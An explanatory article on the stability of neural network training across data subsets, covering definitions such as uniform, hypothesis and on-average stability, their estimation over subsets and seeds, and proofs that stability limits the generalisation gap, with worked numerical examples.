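# Stability of neural network training across data subsets, and its relation to generalisation

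## What is the generalisation gap, and what does stability have to do with it?

A training procedure is *stable* if the network it produces changes little when part of its training data changes. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights, and training adjusts those weights using examples. The examples are only a sample, so another week of collecting photographs, or another random half of the same archive, would have given a different training set and a somewhat different network. A network that does well on its training examples may also do much worse on new ones, and statisticians began studying sensitivity to the training data in the 1970s because it bears on this problem.

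### Training loss, test loss and the gap

A training set consists of n examples drawn independently from a probability distribution D. One example z might be a photograph with its correct label. A *loss* function ℓ(w, z) measures how badly a network with weights w does on z. The simplest loss is 0 for the right class and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate.

The *training loss* is the average loss on the n training examples. The *test loss* is the expected loss on a new example from D. Nobody can compute the test loss exactly, since D is unknown, but anyone can estimate it on examples that played no part in training. The *generalisation gap* is the test loss minus the training loss, which gives

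test loss = training loss + generalisation gap.

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call this identity tautological yet important: once an optimiser has pushed the training loss close to zero, the gap is all that remains to worry about. (The vocabulary varies. Some writers call the gap the "generalisation error", while Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, use that phrase for the test loss itself.)

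A network fixed before anyone looks at the data has no generalisation gap on average, because its training error is a sample average whose expected value is the test error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on such averages, the probability that the test error exceeds the training error by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). With n = 50,000 examples, an excess of at least 0.55 percentage points has a less than 5 per cent chance of occurring. This argument fails for a trained network, because its weights were chosen using the same examples on which its training error is measured.

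The generalisation gap measures only the difference between a network's performance on its training sample and its performance on the distribution that sample came from. Hardt and Recht stress that a network with a small gap can still fail badly when conditions in use differ even slightly from those in training.

### The training procedure as a map

Stability is a property of the training procedure, which maps a training set and a seed to a trained network. The procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and the stopping rule. The seed stands for all the randomness in the procedure: the initial weights, the order of the examples, and any random changes to the network or the images during training.

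The usual optimiser is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At step t it takes one training example zᵢ, computes the gradient of the loss on it (the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest) and moves a little the other way:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, zᵢ).

The number ηₜ is the *step size*, or learning rate. In practice, each step averages the gradient over a small *batch* of examples, and one pass through the whole training set is an *epoch*. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps. Some implementations pick examples at random at every step, while others shuffle the training set and cycle through it. The theorems in *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) cover both. Most training runs last many epochs, so each example can influence the weights many times.

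Two networks can therefore differ because they were trained on different data or because they used different random seeds. Even when trained on exactly the same images, networks with different seeds will generally disagree on some new images. Isolating the effect of the data requires holding the seed fixed or averaging over many seeds. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoided the issue by considering only deterministic procedures. Hardt and colleagues wanted results about SGD, which is random, so their definition averages over the seed.

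### Two extreme procedures

Suppose a task has ten equally common classes of photograph, and a procedure stores every training example. It returns the stored label for any photograph it has stored and answers "cat" for every other photograph. Its training error is zero. Its test error is 90 per cent, because new photographs almost never repeat old ones, so its generalisation gap is 90 percentage points.

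A procedure that outputs "cat" for every input is perfectly stable, because changing the training set has no effect on it. Its expected training error and expected test error are both 90 per cent, so its expected gap is zero. The first procedure is equally useless by test error, but its gap is nearly the largest possible.

Stability can at best guarantee a small gap. A low test error also requires a low training loss, which stability does not guarantee. Hardt and colleagues claim only that *if* SGD reaches a low training loss within a reasonable number of steps, the network will also do well on new examples.

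The storing procedure is unstable on its training photographs, although it could be mistaken for stable because its answers don't change on other photographs. If we replace a stored photograph of a truck with one of a frog, its answers change only on those two photographs. But its answer on the truck goes from right to wrong, the largest change possible, and the training error is an average over photographs that would each change this way if replaced. Any formal definition of stability therefore has to specify which examples we measure the change on.

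The single-nearest-neighbour rule is a real method that comes close to the storing procedure. It gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, point out that when the inputs have a continuous distribution, this rule has zero training error with probability one, whatever its true error. They also proved that the training error becomes a reasonable estimate of the true error if the rule instead takes a vote among the k nearest examples and k is large. The procedure still uses its data, but each example is only one vote in k, so removing it seldom changes the outcome.

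Many procedures have a setting that moves them between the extremes, commonly the strength of a penalty on large weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, explains that the result may be sensitive to individual examples if the penalty is too weak, while too strong a penalty pulls the weights towards zero whatever the data show. A procedure with an extremely strong penalty is like the one that answers "cat" to everything.

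### Other things called stability

Engineers who train large language models usually call a run "stable" when its training loss comes down smoothly. *K2-V2* (2025), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, defines loss spikes as sharp jumps that interrupt an otherwise steady loss curve. Most of the spikes in the team's run came in the first 40 per cent of training, and the team rolled the model back to an earlier state only for the wide, harmful ones. Spikes happen within one run on one dataset, whereas stability here refers to how outcomes compare across runs on different datasets. The storing procedure does no optimisation, so it never has a spike.

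The "edge of stability" is a related idea from optimisation theory. Suppose the loss is a one-dimensional bowl, ½ax², where a is the curvature. A gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηa. If a is larger than 2/η, that factor is below −1, and each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks using the whole training set for each gradient step and tracked the sharpness, which is the curvature of the training loss in its steepest direction. The sharpness rose to 2/η (200 for a step size of 0.01) and then hovered just above it, while the loss fluctuated in the short term but fell in the long term. They state that they are not claiming a connection between sharpness and generalisation. Such overshooting can produce a loss spike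 in a model with only two weights, but according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), whether the spikes in large runs have the same cause is an open question.

Robustness to altered inputs is also different from stability. A robustness test keeps the trained network fixed, adds noise to an input such as a photograph, and checks whether the answer changes. Bousquet and Elisseeff explained at the outset that sensitivity analysis in engineering usually aims at systems that noisy inputs will not disrupt, while they wanted to know how the composition of the training set influences the learned function.

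### Why counting parameters was not enough

Before stability became a common tool, the standard way to limit the gap was to limit the choice of functions. If an architecture can express only a modest variety of functions, it is unlikely that any of them fits the training set well by luck. The usual measure of variety for two-class problems is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension: the size of the largest set of inputs that the architecture can label in every possible way. In the form Hardt and Recht give, with probability 1 − δ the gap of *every* function in the class is at most

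√((VC dimension × ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n).

For many families of models the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, so for large networks the formula gives a limit too high to be informative. Hardt and Recht report on an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters, trained on 50,000 images from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. Without any explicit measure against overfitting, it classified every training image correctly and 85.75 per cent of the test images, a gap of about 14 percentage points. If the parameter count is used in place of the VC dimension, the formula gives a limit of roughly 19 for a gap that cannot exceed 1. This calculation is rough because CIFAR-10 has ten classes instead of two, but a more careful one would not make the bound useful. Such a bound is called *vacuous* because it is true but rules nothing out.

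Some modern networks have fewer parameters than training data points. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), also by the K2 Team, has about 379 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The same arithmetic gives 0.87 for this model, which is hardly more useful, and it assumes independent draws, which tokens of running text are not.

The number of parameters is not a reliable guide to the variety of labellings a classifier can produce. Zhao gives the example of a classifier that outputs the sign of sin(ax). It has only one parameter, a, but its VC dimension is infinite, because with the right a the wave can match any pattern of labels on any number of suitably chosen points.

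A deeper problem is that the bound has to hold for every function the architecture can express, including those that training would never reach. Large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so their architecture alone cannot explain why the gap is small on real data. The explanation must also involve the data or the training procedure. A stability bound takes the training procedure into account by covering only the network that it returns. Other approaches consider the size of the weights or how confidently the network separates the classes. Hardt and Recht say that what governs generalisation is still debated.

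### From nearest neighbours to uniform stability

Researchers used the idea of stability before it had that name. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) dates its first use to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 analysis of an early form of support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin). Most accounts, including *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018), start with Rogers and Wagner's *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules* (1978).

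Rogers and Wagner studied rules that classify a point using its k nearest training examples. The leave-one-out estimate of such a rule's error comes from deleting each of the n examples in turn and classifying it with the rest. They proved that, whatever the distribution of the data, the mean squared difference between this estimate and the true error is at most A/n, where the constant A depends only on k and the number of classes.

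A year later Devroye and Wagner showed that the probability of a large difference shrinks exponentially as n grows. Their proof uses the geometric fact that, in a space of given dimension, a point can be the nearest neighbour of only so many others (two on a line, six in a plane). One example can therefore influence only a limited number of decisions. VC theory could not provide a bound here, because the nearest-neighbour rule can produce functions of unlimited variety.

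Neither paper mentioned stability. Kearns and Ron defined and named the notion in 1999, according to both Bousquet and Elisseeff and *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules* (2019). They also proved what they called sanity-check bounds, which show that for a class of finite VC dimension, stability arguments do no worse than arguments based on the VC dimension. Breiman had already addressed instability in practice with bagging (1996), which trains many predictors on random subsamples of the data and averages them. Averaging reduces the variation between one sample and the next, though Bousquet and Elisseeff noted that no theorem guaranteed a lower test error.

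Bousquet and Elisseeff turned these pieces into a general method. In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Performance*, they had derived bounds that depend on how a procedure searches the space of functions, not on the size of that space. Their 2002 article introduced uniform stability, the strictest notion then in use, which limits the change in loss for every possible training set and test point. They showed that support vector machines and a broad family of penalised methods are uniformly stable. Their examples did not include neural networks, which do not meet the conditions that such proofs need.

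Those conditions and the bounds themselves use four terms. A loss is *L-Lipschitz* if moving the weights by a distance d changes it by at most L·d. It is *β-smooth* if the same move changes its gradient by at most β·d. A loss is *convex* if its graph never goes below any of its tangents, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a valley above the lowest point. The penalised methods of 2002 have convex losses, but a neural network's loss is in general not convex in its weights. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when the two are the same. It can, for instance, compare the distribution of trained networks with a reference distribution fixed before training.

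## How is stability across random subsets defined and estimated?

The many definitions of stability differ in which two training sets they compare, where they compare the resulting networks, and whether they use the worst case or an average. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, warn that many of these definitions are not comparable and that slightly changing one can greatly alter its behaviour. The classical definitions compare training sets that differ in a single example, and comparisons of whole random subsets extend the same idea.

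### Changing one example

Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be a training set and A(S) the network that the training procedure returns. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by a fresh draw z′ᵢ, and let S⁻ⁱ be S without zᵢ. For now, the random seed is the same in every run.

*Uniform stability* takes the worst case over everything:

ε = sup |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z)|.

The supremum (in effect, the maximum) runs over all training sets S, positions i, replacements z′ᵢ and test points z. Bousquet and Elisseeff's definition removes an example instead of replacing it. If removal changes the loss by at most β, replacement changes it by at most 2β, because S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ each become S⁻ⁱ when one example is removed.

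*Data-dependent uniform stability*, as Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, define it, averages over training sets but keeps the worst replacement and the worst test point:

sup E |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z)|, with the expectation over S.

*Pointwise hypothesis stability* also averages over the replacement, and it measures the loss at the example that left the training set:

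E |ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ)|.

This formula comes from *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005), which corrected a mistake in the 2002 version. That version compared a set of n examples with a set of n − 1.

*Hypothesis stability* measures the loss at a fresh point z instead:

E |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), z)|.

*Leave-one-out stability* removes an example and measures the loss at that same example:

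(1/n) Σᵢ E |ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)|.

*On-average stability* takes the absolute value only at the end, so rises and falls in the loss can cancel:

| (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), z′ᵢ) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′ᵢ)] |.

The point z′ᵢ is new for A(S) but is a training example for A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), so this quantity equals the size of the expected generalisation gap.

The procedure that stores its training photographs and answers "cat" to every other photograph shows how much these choices matter. With ten equally common classes and a loss of 0 or 1, it scores as follows.

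| Notion | Training sets | Change | Loss measured at | Value for the storing procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | worst case | replace one | worst point | 1 |
| Data-dependent uniform | average | worst replacement | worst point | 1 |
| Pointwise hypothesis | average | replace one | the example that left | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | average | remove one | the example that left | 0.9 |
| On-average | average, with signs | replace one | the example that came in | 0.9 |
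| Hypothesis | average | remove one | a fresh point | 0 |

Hypothesis stability does not detect the defect because a fresh photograph is almost never the one removed from the training set. But Bousquet and Elisseeff use it to bound the difference between the test loss and the leave-one-out estimate, which are both 90 per cent for the storing procedure.

### Which notion implies which

Uniform stability under removal implies all the others, since an average cannot exceed the maximum. Pointwise hypothesis stability implies on-average stability, because letting positive and negative changes cancel cannot increase the result.

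Pointwise hypothesis stability also implies that losses at fresh points change little when one training example is replaced. *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (Kutin and Niyogi, 2002) gives the argument for probabilities instead of averages. Putting a fresh point z in position i of S gives a third training set, which is one swap away from both S and S⁽ⁱ⁾, with z as the example that moves in each swap. If such a swap changes the loss at z by β on average, then the losses of A(S) and A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) at z differ by at most 2β on average. The reverse implication fails, as the storing procedure shows.

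*Error stability* is weaker still, because it compares only the two test losses, |E ℓ(A(S), z) − E ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), z)|, with the expectations over z. Two networks that fail on different inputs can have the same test loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff remark that hypothesis stability implies error stability. This is true on average over training sets, but their definition requires error stability for every S, which hypothesis stability does not guarantee. Kutin and Niyogi also show that error stability does not limit the gap. Their counterexample is a variant of the storing procedure in which each stored label applies only within a tiny distance of the stored point.

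Removing a training example is not generally equivalent to replacing one. For example, suppose a procedure answers "cat" when the number of training examples is even and "dog" when it is odd. Removing an example always changes the answer, but replacing one never does.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues order four versions of leave-one-out stability strictly by strength and give an example separating each from the next. In one example, the data are n zeros and ones, and the procedure predicts the next digit. A majority vote is stable on average, because removing a digit changes the outcome only when the vote is nearly tied, which happens with probability of order 1/√n. But nearly tied training sets exist for every n, so the worst-case change is always 1. For large n, only procedures that give the same answer whatever the data are stable in the worst case on this task.

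In another of their examples, when the vote is close, the procedure outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, so removing any single 1 flips its answer. The average absolute change in loss stays near a quarter or above as n grows. But the flips raise the loss about as often as they lower it, so the signed average goes to zero. On-average stability therefore describes the gap accurately but is a poor measure of how sensitive individual predictions are.

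### The probability of a large change

Some definitions limit how often a large change occurs. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, call a procedure (ε, δ)-stable if

P(|fₙ(x) − fₙ₋₁(x)| > ε) ≤ δ,

where fₙ is the model trained on n examples, fₙ₋₁ is the model trained with the same seed on all but one of them, and x is a new input. In this definition ε is a tolerance that the user picks, and δ is the share of cases allowed to exceed it. The storing procedure passes with δ = 0, because x is new.

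A bound on the average change can be converted into a bound on the probability of a large change, and vice versa. If a prediction changes by 0.001 on average, then by Markov's inequality it changes by more than 0.1 in at most 1 per cent of cases. Conversely, if no change can exceed M, an (ε, δ)-stable procedure has an average change of at most ε + δM.

Kutin and Niyogi likewise use probabilities to define stability of the loss. Their *cross-validation stability* requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss at a new example changes by at most β when that example replaces another in the training set. Their *overlap stability* requires the same of the average loss on the n − 1 examples that the two training sets share. They call the combination "training stability", which refers only to these effects of single swaps, not to comparisons of whole subsets or to how smoothly an optimiser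 runs.

### Weights, losses, probabilities or classes

All of these definitions can use different measures of change. The strictest is the distance between the two sets of weights. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the weights, networks whose weights are close together must have similar losses. But networks whose weights are far apart can still behave identically, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights without changing the outputs.

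Comparing losses avoids this problem but requires labels. It can also hide differences between networks, since one that mistakes a truck for a frog and one that mistakes it for a ship have the same error on that image.

Comparing predicted classes requires no labels, but it is too coarse for worst-case definitions of stability. Kutin and Niyogi point out that a procedure that outputs only class labels and has uniform stability below 1 must return the same classifier for every training set. The error on a point can change only by 0 or 1, so a bound below 1 means that swapping one training example cannot change any prediction. Repeated swaps can turn any training set into any other, so the classifier must be the same for all of them.

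Comparing predicted probabilities also requires no labels, and it shows finer differences than *disagreement*, the share of inputs on which two networks choose different classes. Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 against "dog", and another gives it 0.49. They choose different classes, so the input counts towards disagreement, but the KL divergence between their predictions is only 0.0008. If the probabilities for "cat" are instead 0.99 and 0.51, both networks choose "cat" and the input does not count, although the divergence is 0.62.

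### From one example to whole subsets

A definition by Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, covers both single examples and subsets. Let A(S) be a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the trained network gives to "cat" for one particular photograph. Their stability parameter is

E[(A(S) − A(S′))²],

where the pair (S, S′) may have any joint distribution. They apply it to deleting one random example and to corrupting a random subset of the data. The same formula covers two random subsets of one dataset, the two complementary halves of a dataset, and two fresh samples.

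These designs give different results even when "training" just means averaging independent numbers with variance 1. If two averages of m numbers each share k numbers, those k cancel in the difference, and the expected squared difference is 2(m − k)/m². The table applies this formula to a pool of ten numbers and to fresh samples.

| Pair of training sets | Size of each | Numbers in common | Expected squared difference |
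|---|---|---|---|
| The pool, and the pool with one number replaced | 10 | 9 | 0.02 |
| Two independent random halves of the pool | 5 | 2.5 on average | 0.2 |
| Two complementary halves of the pool | 5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Two fresh samples of ten | 10 | 0 | 0.2 |

Complementary halves differ twice as much as two fresh samples of ten because they are equivalent to two fresh samples of five. This equivalence holds for any training procedure, not just averaging, because disjoint parts of an independently drawn dataset are themselves independent. Disjoint subsets therefore give a valid estimate of stability at the size of the subset, but not at the size of the full dataset.

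The averages of two independent random halves of ten numbers have the same expected squared difference as those of two fresh samples of ten, because halving the sample size doubles the squared difference and the overlap halves it again. This is true only of halves. Two independent random subsets of eight share 6.4 numbers on average, and their expected squared difference is 0.05, compared with 0.25 for two fresh samples of eight. Large overlapping subsets therefore make a procedure look much more stable than it would be on new data. For averages, one can correct for the overlap exactly. For neural networks, nothing guarantees that the effects of smaller size and overlap cancel, even with halves.

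Averaging over many pairs of halves from the same pool removes the randomness of the split, but the result still depends on which pool was drawn. As the number of complementary splits grows, the average squared difference approaches 0.4 times the sample variance of the ten numbers in the pool, and that variance may be well above or below 1.

### Separating the data from the seed

So far the seed has been fixed. Elisseeff and colleagues define stability for randomised training, with the initial weights of a neural network as one example of the randomness, and they use the same seed r on both datasets:

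E |ℓ(A(S, r), z) − ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ, r), z)|.

In an earlier definition by Kearns and Ron, the second run used a new seed. Elisseeff and colleagues object that this adds instability unrelated to the data. They use the same seed for both datasets and leave an empty slot in place of the removed example, so that the other random choices don't change. Reusing the seed removes only the part of its effect that is the same on both datasets.

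The alternative is to average the seed out. Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, do this with two separate quantities. Let f(w, x) be the class probabilities that a network with weights w gives for input x. *Inconsistency* compares networks trained on the same data with different seeds:

C = E KL(f(w, x) ‖ f(w′, x)), where w and w′ come from two runs on the same S.

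Now let f̄(S, x) be the average prediction for x over all seeds, given training set S. *Output instability* compares these averages for two independent training sets:

E KL(f̄(S, x) ‖ f̄(S′, x)).

Both expectations are also taken over training sets and new inputs x, and neither quantity involves a label. Johnson and Zhang prove a bound on the gap that combines the two quantities with the mutual information between the weights and the training set. This mutual information measures how much the distribution of trained weights shifts, on average, from one training set to another. They see no way to estimate it for a deep network with a reasonable amount of computation.

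The storing procedure's answers on new inputs never change, so its inconsistency and output instability are both zero. Low values of these measures therefore do not guarantee a small generalisation gap.

Inconsistency and disagreement can also move in opposite directions. Johnson and Zhang trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on a tenth of ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. During training, inconsistency rose while disagreement fell until the end, when it rose too. They expect such differences on hard tasks, where networks are rarely confident and a small change in probability can change the chosen class.

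### K subsets, J seeds

To estimate both quantities, Johnson and Zhang use the following protocol:

1. Take K disjoint training sets from the available data.
2. Train J networks on each, with different seeds.
3. Run all K × J networks on unlabelled inputs that belong to neither the training data nor the test data.
4. Average the KL divergence over pairs of networks that share a training set. This estimates inconsistency.
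5. Average the J predictions for each training set, and then average the KL divergence between these mean predictions over pairs of training sets. This estimates output instability.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used four training sets of 4,000 images with eight seeds each, or 32 networks per training procedure. The ImageNet experiments used four sets of 120,000 images with four seeds each, or 16 networks.

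On CIFAR, the estimate of output instability is less reliable than the estimate of inconsistency. The inconsistency estimate uses 28 pairs of networks for each of the four training sets, while the output instability estimate uses only six pairs of training sets, all formed from the same four sets. If a prediction is normally distributed across training sets, an estimate of its variance from four sets has a standard error of about 80 per cent of the true variance. Averaging over thousands of inputs reduces this error, but by less than it would if the predictions did not all depend on the same four sets.

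### How seed noise leaks into the estimate

Output instability is defined using averages over all seeds, but an experiment has only J seeds. The effect of this is easiest to see with squared differences. Suppose that, for one photograph, the predicted probability of "cat" varies between seeds with variance 0.04 on any one training set, and its average over all seeds varies between training sets with variance 0.01.

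If we train a single network on each of two subsets with different seeds, the expected squared difference is 2 × (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.10. Four fifths of that comes from the seed. Averaging four seeds per subset reduces the seed's contribution to the variance from 0.04 to 0.01, so the variance between subset averages is

0.01 + 0.04/4 = 0.02,

which is still double the true value. With eight seeds it is 0.015, and with sixteen 0.0125.

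For squared differences, the error can be corrected by estimating the seed variance from the spread of the J networks on the same subset, dividing it by J, and subtracting the result. This gives the correct value, 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. The KL divergence has no equally exact correction, but its error is also upward, because the divergence is jointly convex in the two predictions and noise in the averages can only raise its expected value. The error matters most when comparing training procedures, because a procedure that is merely noisier from seed to seed will also appear more sensitive to its data.

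### Cost and lost data

Splitting a dataset into K equal parts and training J networks on each takes about as much computation as J full-size runs, provided the number of epochs stays the same. Johnson and Zhang used smaller subsets, so their 32 CIFAR networks together process 128,000 images per epoch, about as many as two and a half networks trained on all 50,000. Overlapping halves take more computation. Training with eight seeds on each of four halves takes as much as 16 full-size runs.

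Estimating the effect of a single example takes even more data if the trials must be independent. Luo and Barber describe the simplest such test. Each trial takes n new labelled examples, trains one model on all of them and another on n − 1 of them with the same seed, and checks whether their predictions at an unlabelled input differ by more than ε. A dataset of 50,000 examples is enough for ten trials at n = 5,000 but only one at n = 50,000.

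Sampling can only give a lower bound on uniform stability, because the largest change found over any number of swaps may be smaller than the worst case. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker describe the exact calculation as usually intractable for deep networks. They therefore define versions that fix the observed dataset S and take the worst case over replacements. The value for one dataset does not by itself bound the expected generalisation gap, which is an average over all the datasets that could have been drawn.

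Using smaller subsets also changes what is measured. For averages, the expected squared difference between two fresh samples of size m is 2/m, so it is 12.5 times as large for samples of 4,000 as for samples of 50,000. No such formula exists for neural networks, and it is not obvious what counts as the same training procedure at a different size. With batches of 64, an epoch takes about 63 steps on 4,000 images and 781 on 50,000. Training on the smaller set for the same number of epochs therefore takes about a twelfth as many steps, while training for the same number of steps uses each image about twelve times as often. Johnson and Zhang tuned their starting procedure to work reasonably well at the smaller size.

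Inconsistency needs only one training set, which can be the full one. Johnson and Zhang found that inconsistency alone tracked the generalisation gap almost as well as the sum of inconsistency and output instability when the final weights had little random noise. They then dropped output instability from their larger experiments, which therefore measure how much the outcome depends on the seed but not how much it depends on the data.

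## Why does insensitivity to one example limit the generalisation gap?

The expected generalisation gap equals the average amount by which including an example in the training set lowers the loss on that example. This holds for any network.

### The swapping proof

Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be the training set, and let z′₁, …, z′ₙ be n further independent draws from the same distribution. As before, S⁽ⁱ⁾ is S with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ.

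1. The example z′ᵢ played no part in training A(S), so it serves as a new example. The expected test loss is therefore E ℓ(A(S), z′ᵢ) for every i.
2. The expected training loss is the average over i of E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ). Because zᵢ and z′ᵢ are independent draws from one distribution, exchanging their names leaves every expected value the same. The exchange turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾ and zᵢ into z′ᵢ, so E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) = E ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′ᵢ).
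3. Subtracting the training loss from the test loss gives

expected gap = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), z′ᵢ) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′ᵢ)].

The right-hand side is on-average replace-one stability without the absolute value. Bousquet and Elisseeff state the identity for procedures whose output does not depend on the order of the examples, so all n terms are equal. The identity also holds for random training if the expected values average over the seed. Each expected value involves only one network, so it makes no difference whether the two runs share a seed.

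The proof requires only that the examples are independent and come from one distribution, so it holds however many weights the network has and whether or not its loss is convex. But step 2 fails for successive frames of a video, for example, because neighbouring frames are not independent.

### A check with ten numbers

Take the averaging procedure again, with ten independent numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. Let m be their average, and let the loss on a number z be (z − m)². A new number z has variance 1 and m has variance 1/10, so the expected test loss is 1.1. The average tends to be closer to the numbers it was computed from, so the expected training loss is 0.9 and the gap is 0.2.

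The replace-one calculation gives the same answer. A fresh number z′ has an expected loss of 1.1 under the old average. Once z′ has replaced one of the ten numbers, it differs from the new average by 0.9 z′ minus a tenth of the sum of the other nine. The variance of that difference is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, which is the new expected loss. Joining the training set therefore lowers the expected loss on z′ by 0.2.

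### From the identity to a guarantee

If a procedure has uniform stability ε, every term in the identity lies between −ε and ε, and so does their average:

|expected gap| ≤ ε.

When training is random, Hardt and colleagues prove this bound under a weaker condition, which limits only how much the loss averaged over seeds changes when one training example changes.

The bound can be loose. If each of the ten numbers is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the worst case is replacing one number with 1 in a sample of ten −1s. The average moves from −1 to −0.8, and the loss at z = 1 falls from 4 to 3.24. So ε is 0.76, while the expected gap is still 0.2. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is also 0.2, but no finite ε exists, because one enormous number can move the average any distance.

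### Regularised convex minimisation

The bound is useful where someone can calculate ε without measuring the gap. The standard case is a penalised method in the style of ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise

F(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w, zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Suppose the loss ℓ is convex and L-Lipschitz in w. The penalty makes F *strongly convex*, which means that moving a distance d from its minimiser raises F by at least (λ/2)d². Let w and w′ be the minimisers for S and S⁽ⁱ⁾, and let d be the distance between them.

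1. Moving from w to w′ raises the objective for S by at least (λ/2)d². Moving from w′ to w raises the objective for S⁽ⁱ⁾ by at least as much. The two increases add up to at least λd².
2. The two objectives differ only in the terms for zᵢ and z′ᵢ, each with weight 1/n. Everything else cancels in the sum, which leaves the change in loss between w and w′ at these two points. Each change is at most Ld, so the sum is at most 2Ld/n.
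3. Therefore λd² ≤ 2Ld/n, and d ≤ 2L/(λn).
4. The loss at any point changes by at most Ld, so ε ≤ 2L²/(λn).

The factor of 2 depends on conventions, such as whether the penalty is λ‖w‖² or half that, so the result is usually given as "of order L²/(λn)". The squared loss of ridge regression has a finite L only if the data and weights are bounded.

A stronger penalty lowers ε but pulls the weights away from the best ones. Let w* be the weights with the lowest test loss. The minimiser's penalised training loss is at most that of w*, and the expected training loss of w* equals its test loss, because w* does not depend on the sample. Adding the gap gives

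expected test loss ≤ test loss of w* + (λ/2)‖w*‖² + 2L²/(λn).

For example, if L = 1, ‖w*‖ = 1 and n = 10,000, then with λ = 0.2 the gap is at most 0.001, but the penalty may increase the loss by up to 0.1. With λ = 0.002, the gap may be as large as 0.1, but the penalty adds at most 0.001. The best compromise is λ = 0.02, where both bounds are 0.01, so the test loss is guaranteed to be within 0.02 of the best possible. This corresponds to ε = 0.01, or 1/√n. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, by Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák, points out that gradient descent on smooth convex losses also has its best guarantee when ε is of order 1/√n.

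The argument does not apply to neural networks, because a penalty of ordinary strength does not make their loss convex. Training also rarely reaches an exact minimiser, which the argument's first step requires.

### One trained network

All of these bounds concern the average gap over many training sets, while most people train one network on one training set. The gap can be negative as well as positive, so large gaps of opposite sign can cancel and leave a small average. For the same reason, we can't apply Markov's inequality, the usual way to get from an average to a probability, because it holds only for quantities that are never negative.

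An artificial two-class procedure shows that the average gap can be zero even when every network has a large one. The procedure stores the training photographs and flips a coin. On heads it gives every stored photograph its correct label, and on tails the wrong one. A second coin flip picks a single label for all other photographs. Averaged over the seed, the loss is 1/2 at every point, whatever the training set. The procedure is therefore perfectly stable by Hardt and colleagues' definition, and its expected gap is zero. But if the two classes are equally common, each network has a test error of 50 per cent and a training error of either 0 or 100 per cent, so its gap is 50 points in one direction or the other.

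High-probability bounds address this problem by limiting the gap on all but a fraction δ of training sets. The bounds below apply to deterministic procedures. For randomised procedures, Feldman and Vondrák either require stability to hold with high probability over the seed as well, or bound only the gap averaged over seeds.

### The 2002 bound and its extra √n

From here on, all losses lie between 0 and 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff start from how far the gap can move when one training example changes. The test loss moves by at most ε. In the training loss, the loss on each of the n − 1 shared examples also moves by at most ε, and the replaced example contributes at most 1/n. The gap therefore moves by at most 2ε + 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which says that a quantity depending only a little on each of many independent variables stays close to its average, then gives, with probability at least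 1 − δ,

gap ≤ ε + (2ε + 1/n) √(n ln(1/δ)/2).

(In the published version, 2ε and 4ε stand in place of ε and 2ε, because Bousquet and Elisseeff define stability by removal.)

The bound works well if ε is of order 1/n. But if ε = 1/√n, then 2ε√n equals 2 for every n, so the bound does not go to zero as the data grows. In the ridge example, with n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.47, although the gap cannot exceed 1.

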